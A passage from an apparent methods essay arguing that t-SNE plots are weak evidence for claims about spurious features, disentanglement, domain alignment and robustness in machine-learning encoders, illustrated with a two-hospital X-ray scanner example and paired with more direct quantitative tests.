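| No shadow, portable scanner | (−1, 1) | (0, −1) |
| No shadow, other scanner | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) |

Both codes place the four patients at the corners of a square. The squared distances are 4 along the sides and 8 along the diagonals for (c, s), and 2 and 4 for the entangled code (u, v), whose square is a smaller, rotated and mirrored copy of the first. The difference in size doesn't matter because t-SNE adjusts σᵢ to reach the chosen perplexity. At a perplexity of about 2.77, σᵢ² is 2 for (c, s) and 1 for (u, v). In both cases t-SNE assigns 42 per cent of each patient's probability to each neighbouring corner and 16 per cent to the opposite one. The two codes therefore have the same affinities and the same t-SNE solutions,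 although the DCI disentanglement score is 1 for (c, s) and 0 for (u, v).

Rescaling a coordinate can change the plot considerably while preserving disentanglement. The definition allows any such rescaling, so the code (c, 3s) is still perfectly disentangled. At the same perplexity, t-SNE now assigns 53 per cent of each patient's probability to the patient with the same scanner, and 25 and 22 per cent to the other two. It would therefore tend to pair the patients by scanner. With the equally disentangled code (3c, s), it would tend to pair them by shadow.

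Researchers sometimes colour the points by a factor, such as object size, and look for a smooth change of colour across the plot. A smooth change can suggest that objects of similar size have similar codes. Rotating the codes would give the same pattern, so the pattern is not evidence that size has its own coordinate. The axes of the plot also have no meaning, because rotating the plot does not change the t-SNE loss.

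### Clean clusters from a spurious feature

In a t-SNE plot coloured by class, each cluster can be almost entirely one colour even if the model has not learned what distinguishes the classes. Suppose the hospital's encoder gives so much weight to the scanner that the codes form one group per scanner. At the first hospital, 95 per cent of patients in the portable-scanner group are ill and 95 per cent in the other group are healthy, so a plot coloured by diagnosis would show two almost pure clusters.

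A separate plot of the second hospital's patients would look nearly as good. There, 90 per cent of the portable-scanner group are healthy and 90 per cent of the other group are ill. The clusters are still clean, but the diagnoses are swapped, so the original head fails. Plotting patients from both hospitals together and colouring them by diagnosis would reveal the problem. Colouring them by scanner would too, but someone would first have to suspect the scanner.

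Plots of training data are especially weak evidence of robustness, because a network that predicts its training labels well usually separates the training classes somewhere in its last layers, whichever features it uses. Zhang and colleagues' plots of PACS therefore cannot show how the network would classify pictures in a new style.

### Overlapping domains with the wrong classes

Two domains can overlap perfectly even when the encoder maps the ill patients of one onto the healthy patients of the other. In their introduction, Sun and colleagues warn of a milder form of this problem, in which adversarial training can bring the domains together but confuse the classes.

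Haeusser and colleagues compared their method with one that directly minimises the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions that is zero only if they are identical. The table shows the estimated MMD between the domains' codes and, in brackets, the error in the target domain.

| Training | Synthetic digits to house numbers | House numbers to handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|
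| Source images only | 0.101 (15.7%) | 0.074 (30.7%) |
| Associative method | 0.042 (8.1%) | 0.211 (2.4%) |
| Minimising MMD | 0.017 (19.3%) | 0.040 (34.1%) |

For synthetic digits, minimising the discrepancy brought the domains closest together but made the error higher than with no adaptation at all. In the t-SNE plot for this task, the two domains look similar but the classes are less distinct. For handwritten digits, the most accurate method had by far the largest discrepancy. (The paper also gives slightly different errors for the last row, 19.1 and 28.5 per cent. With the second of these, minimising MMD would have helped a little on handwritten digits.)

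Counting the clusters in a t-SNE plot does not show whether the classes are correctly aligned. Kurmi, Kumar and Namboodiri (2019), in *Attending to Discriminative Certainty for Domain Adaptation*, report that their model correctly aligns the Amazon and webcam images in exactly 31 clusters, one for each class. The count would be the same if two classes of webcam images had swapped clusters. The accuracy of 97.0 per cent in the target domain shows, even without the plot, that few images can be in the wrong cluster.

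Many papers, including those by Yang and colleagues and Sun and colleagues, also colour the points in these plots by class. If the colours show the true classes, a large swap should be visible. But this requires labels for the target images, and anyone who has those labels can calculate the accuracy.

### Unfamiliar inputs among familiar ones

Plotting new inputs together with the training data can fail to reveal that a model encodes them very differently, because t-SNE can draw distant outliers inside existing clusters. This happened with the fraudulent transactions that Bergam and colleagues plotted. Suppose a hospital tries out a new X-ray machine, and the encoder gives the first few images codes far from any in the training data. The plot might place these images among the healthy patients, and someone could conclude that the encoder handles the new machine well.

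The risk is probably greatest for a few scattered images. Images in a large batch with similar codes would be one another's neighbours and could form their own cluster. In either case, it is safer to measure how far each new code is from the nearest training code and compare this with the same distance for held-out images from the old machine.

### Why the misuse persists

Years of warnings about t-SNE seem to have had little effect. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 136 papers from visual analytics, a field that develops interactive displays for exploring data. t-SNE was used in 75 of them and UMAP in 31. Across all methods, 44 per cent of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. Misuse was still common after widely read guides to t-SNE and UMAP came out in 2016 and 2019.

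Jeon and colleagues define misuse as using a method to study a property it does not aim to preserve. From earlier benchmarks and user studies, they judge t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding clusters, outliers and a point's neighbours. They recommend PCA or multidimensional scaling for comparing distances, cluster densities or the separability of classes. Multidimensional scaling tries to preserve the distances between all pairs of points. Separability matters most here, because researchers often use t-SNE and UMAP plots to explain how a trained model distinguishes classes. t-SNE can show how much classes are mixed, but it exaggerates the distance between them.

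They also interviewed 12 people who use these methods. Eight had adjusted the settings by hand to get a plot that was attractive or easy to interpret, with well-separated classes or clusters, and four had done so without understanding what the settings do. The separation may therefore partly reflect the choice of settings, which weakens the plots as evidence. Three participants used UMAP because they feared that reviewers would criticise a less familiar method. Of eight experts on dimensionality reduction, five blamed well-maintained software that makes t-SNE and UMAP much easier to run than the alternatives, and two suspected that people prefer plots with clear clusters.

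The review did not sample machine-learning papers, so its percentages do not measure how often robustness researchers misread t-SNE. Jeon and colleagues suspect that misuse is even more common outside visual analytics, where people may know less about these methods, but they did not measure this. They also classify each use only coarsely, by method and not by settings such as perplexity, because nearly all the papers left those settings out.

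Jeon and colleagues' favourable view of how t-SNE shows outliers conflicts with the theorem by Bergam and colleagues, which limits how far from the other points t-SNE can draw an outlier. Jeon and colleagues rely on a user study in which people found outliers more successfully with t-SNE and UMAP than with PCA. Both results could be correct if they concern different outliers. Jeon and colleagues include points whose cluster membership is doubtful, which a method that preserves neighbourhoods may show well. The theorem concerns points far from everything else. Data from a new camera or hospital may well be of this kind, so the theorem seems the better guide for distribution shift.

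Replacing t-SNE with PCA would not make plots reliable in general. PCA can miss structure that lies outside its first two directions, and Jeon and colleagues note that it becomes less faithful when the data are not normally distributed. Bergam and colleagues also cite a 2025 result by Snoeck and others that any method of drawing data in a fixed number of dimensions must misrepresent the neighbourhoods in most datasets.

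### What a plot can do

A t-SNE plot is useful for suggesting hypotheses. If the healthy patients form two clusters, a researcher can look at the X-rays in each and might notice that one cluster contains most of the portable-scanner images. This is a good reason to test whether the model relies on the scanner, a possibility that researchers may not have considered before. A point with one class's colour inside another class's cluster might be mislabelled, which someone can check by looking at the image.

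Such leads are more credible if the pattern appears at several perplexities and from several random starts. Jeon and colleagues recommend choosing the settings with a numerical measure of how faithful the plot is to the data, and marking the points that the plot distorts most. These precautions make it more likely that the plot reflects the distances between codes, but the pattern could still come from a spurious feature.

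### A better test for each claim

Once a plot has suggested a claim, there is usually a more direct way to test it.

| Claim | Test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model is robust | Accuracy after a stated shift, for each group | Other shifts |
| The code has discarded a spurious feature | A probe for that feature | Information that the probe is too simple to find |
| Each factor has its own coordinate | The DCI scores | Factors without labels |
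| The domains are aligned | Proxy A-distance | Whether the classes match |
| The classes are far apart | Distances between the original codes | Whether they stay apart after a shift |
| The head relies on a factor | Changing that factor's coordinate | Factors spread over unknown coordinates |

The proxy A-distance measures how easily one can tell two domains apart from their codes. One trains a classifier to distinguish source codes from target codes and measures its error ε on new examples. As Kurmi and colleagues define it, the distance is

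d_A = 2(1 − 2ε).

The distance is 0 if the classifier can only guess, 1.6 if it is wrong one time in ten, and 2 if it is always right. For the webcam task, the paper reports a much smaller distance for features from its own method than for those from an unadapted network or an older adversarial method.

The measure comes from a theorem by Ben-David and colleagues, which Yang and colleagues state as

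target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ.

Here d is a related distance between the domains, and λ is the lowest total error, source plus target, a single head can achieve. If the domain classifiers are flexible enough, d is at most 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the error of the best one. A weaker classifier makes more mistakes, so it can make the domains look more alike than they are.

A small distance guarantees little if λ is large. At each of the two hospitals, half the patients have a shadow and half are imaged with the portable scanner, so a code that contains only the shadow or only the scanner has a proxy A-distance of 0. But a head that predicts from the shadow is wrong for 20 per cent of patients at both hospitals, while one that predicts from the scanner is wrong for 5 per cent at the first and 90 per cent at the second. λ is therefore 0.40 for the shadow and 0.95 for the scanner. Calculating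 λ requires labels from the target domain, which are missing in domain adaptation.

A large distance is not necessarily harmful either. A classifier can often identify the hospital from the full code (c, s), because the shadow and the scanner agree for 77 per cent of patients at the first hospital and 26 per cent at the second. The distance is 1.02, yet the repaired head, which ignores the scanner, is right for 80 per cent of patients at both hospitals.

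To check whether classes are separated, one can compute the silhouette score from the original codes. Bergam and colleagues show a t-SNE plot of 100 points from 100-dimensional data in which two obvious clusters have a silhouette score of 0.918, but the same two groups score only 0.006 in the original data. Noise in many coordinates can lower the score without destroying the clusters, so it also helps to test whether a linear probe can tell the classes apart on new examples. Zhang and colleagues infer compactness and uniformity from their plots, but one can measure both directly using the distances between codes.

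A probe can show whether a code contains a spurious feature, but not whether the head uses it. A probe for the scanner would be perfectly accurate on the hospital's code both before and after the repair, because the repair changes only the head. Changing s while holding c fixed tests whether the head uses the scanner. For a patient without a shadow, changing s from −1 to 1 raises the original head's estimated probability of illness from 1.3 to 82.6 per cent, while the repaired head's estimate stays at 20 per cent.

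In the entangled code, the same change moves both coordinates, from (−1, 0) to (0, −1), so making it requires knowing how the code represents the scanner. If nobody knows, one can instead edit the image, as Wiles and colleagues did with CycleGAN to create training data, and encode it again. The edit may also change something else, such as lung contrast, so it is worth checking some edited images by eye.

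Accuracy after a shift is the most direct test of robustness, although it too depends on how the researchers chose the model. For their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues chose the model using validation data from the same distribution as the test domain, so their 87.2 per cent accuracy on PACS is probably optimistic.
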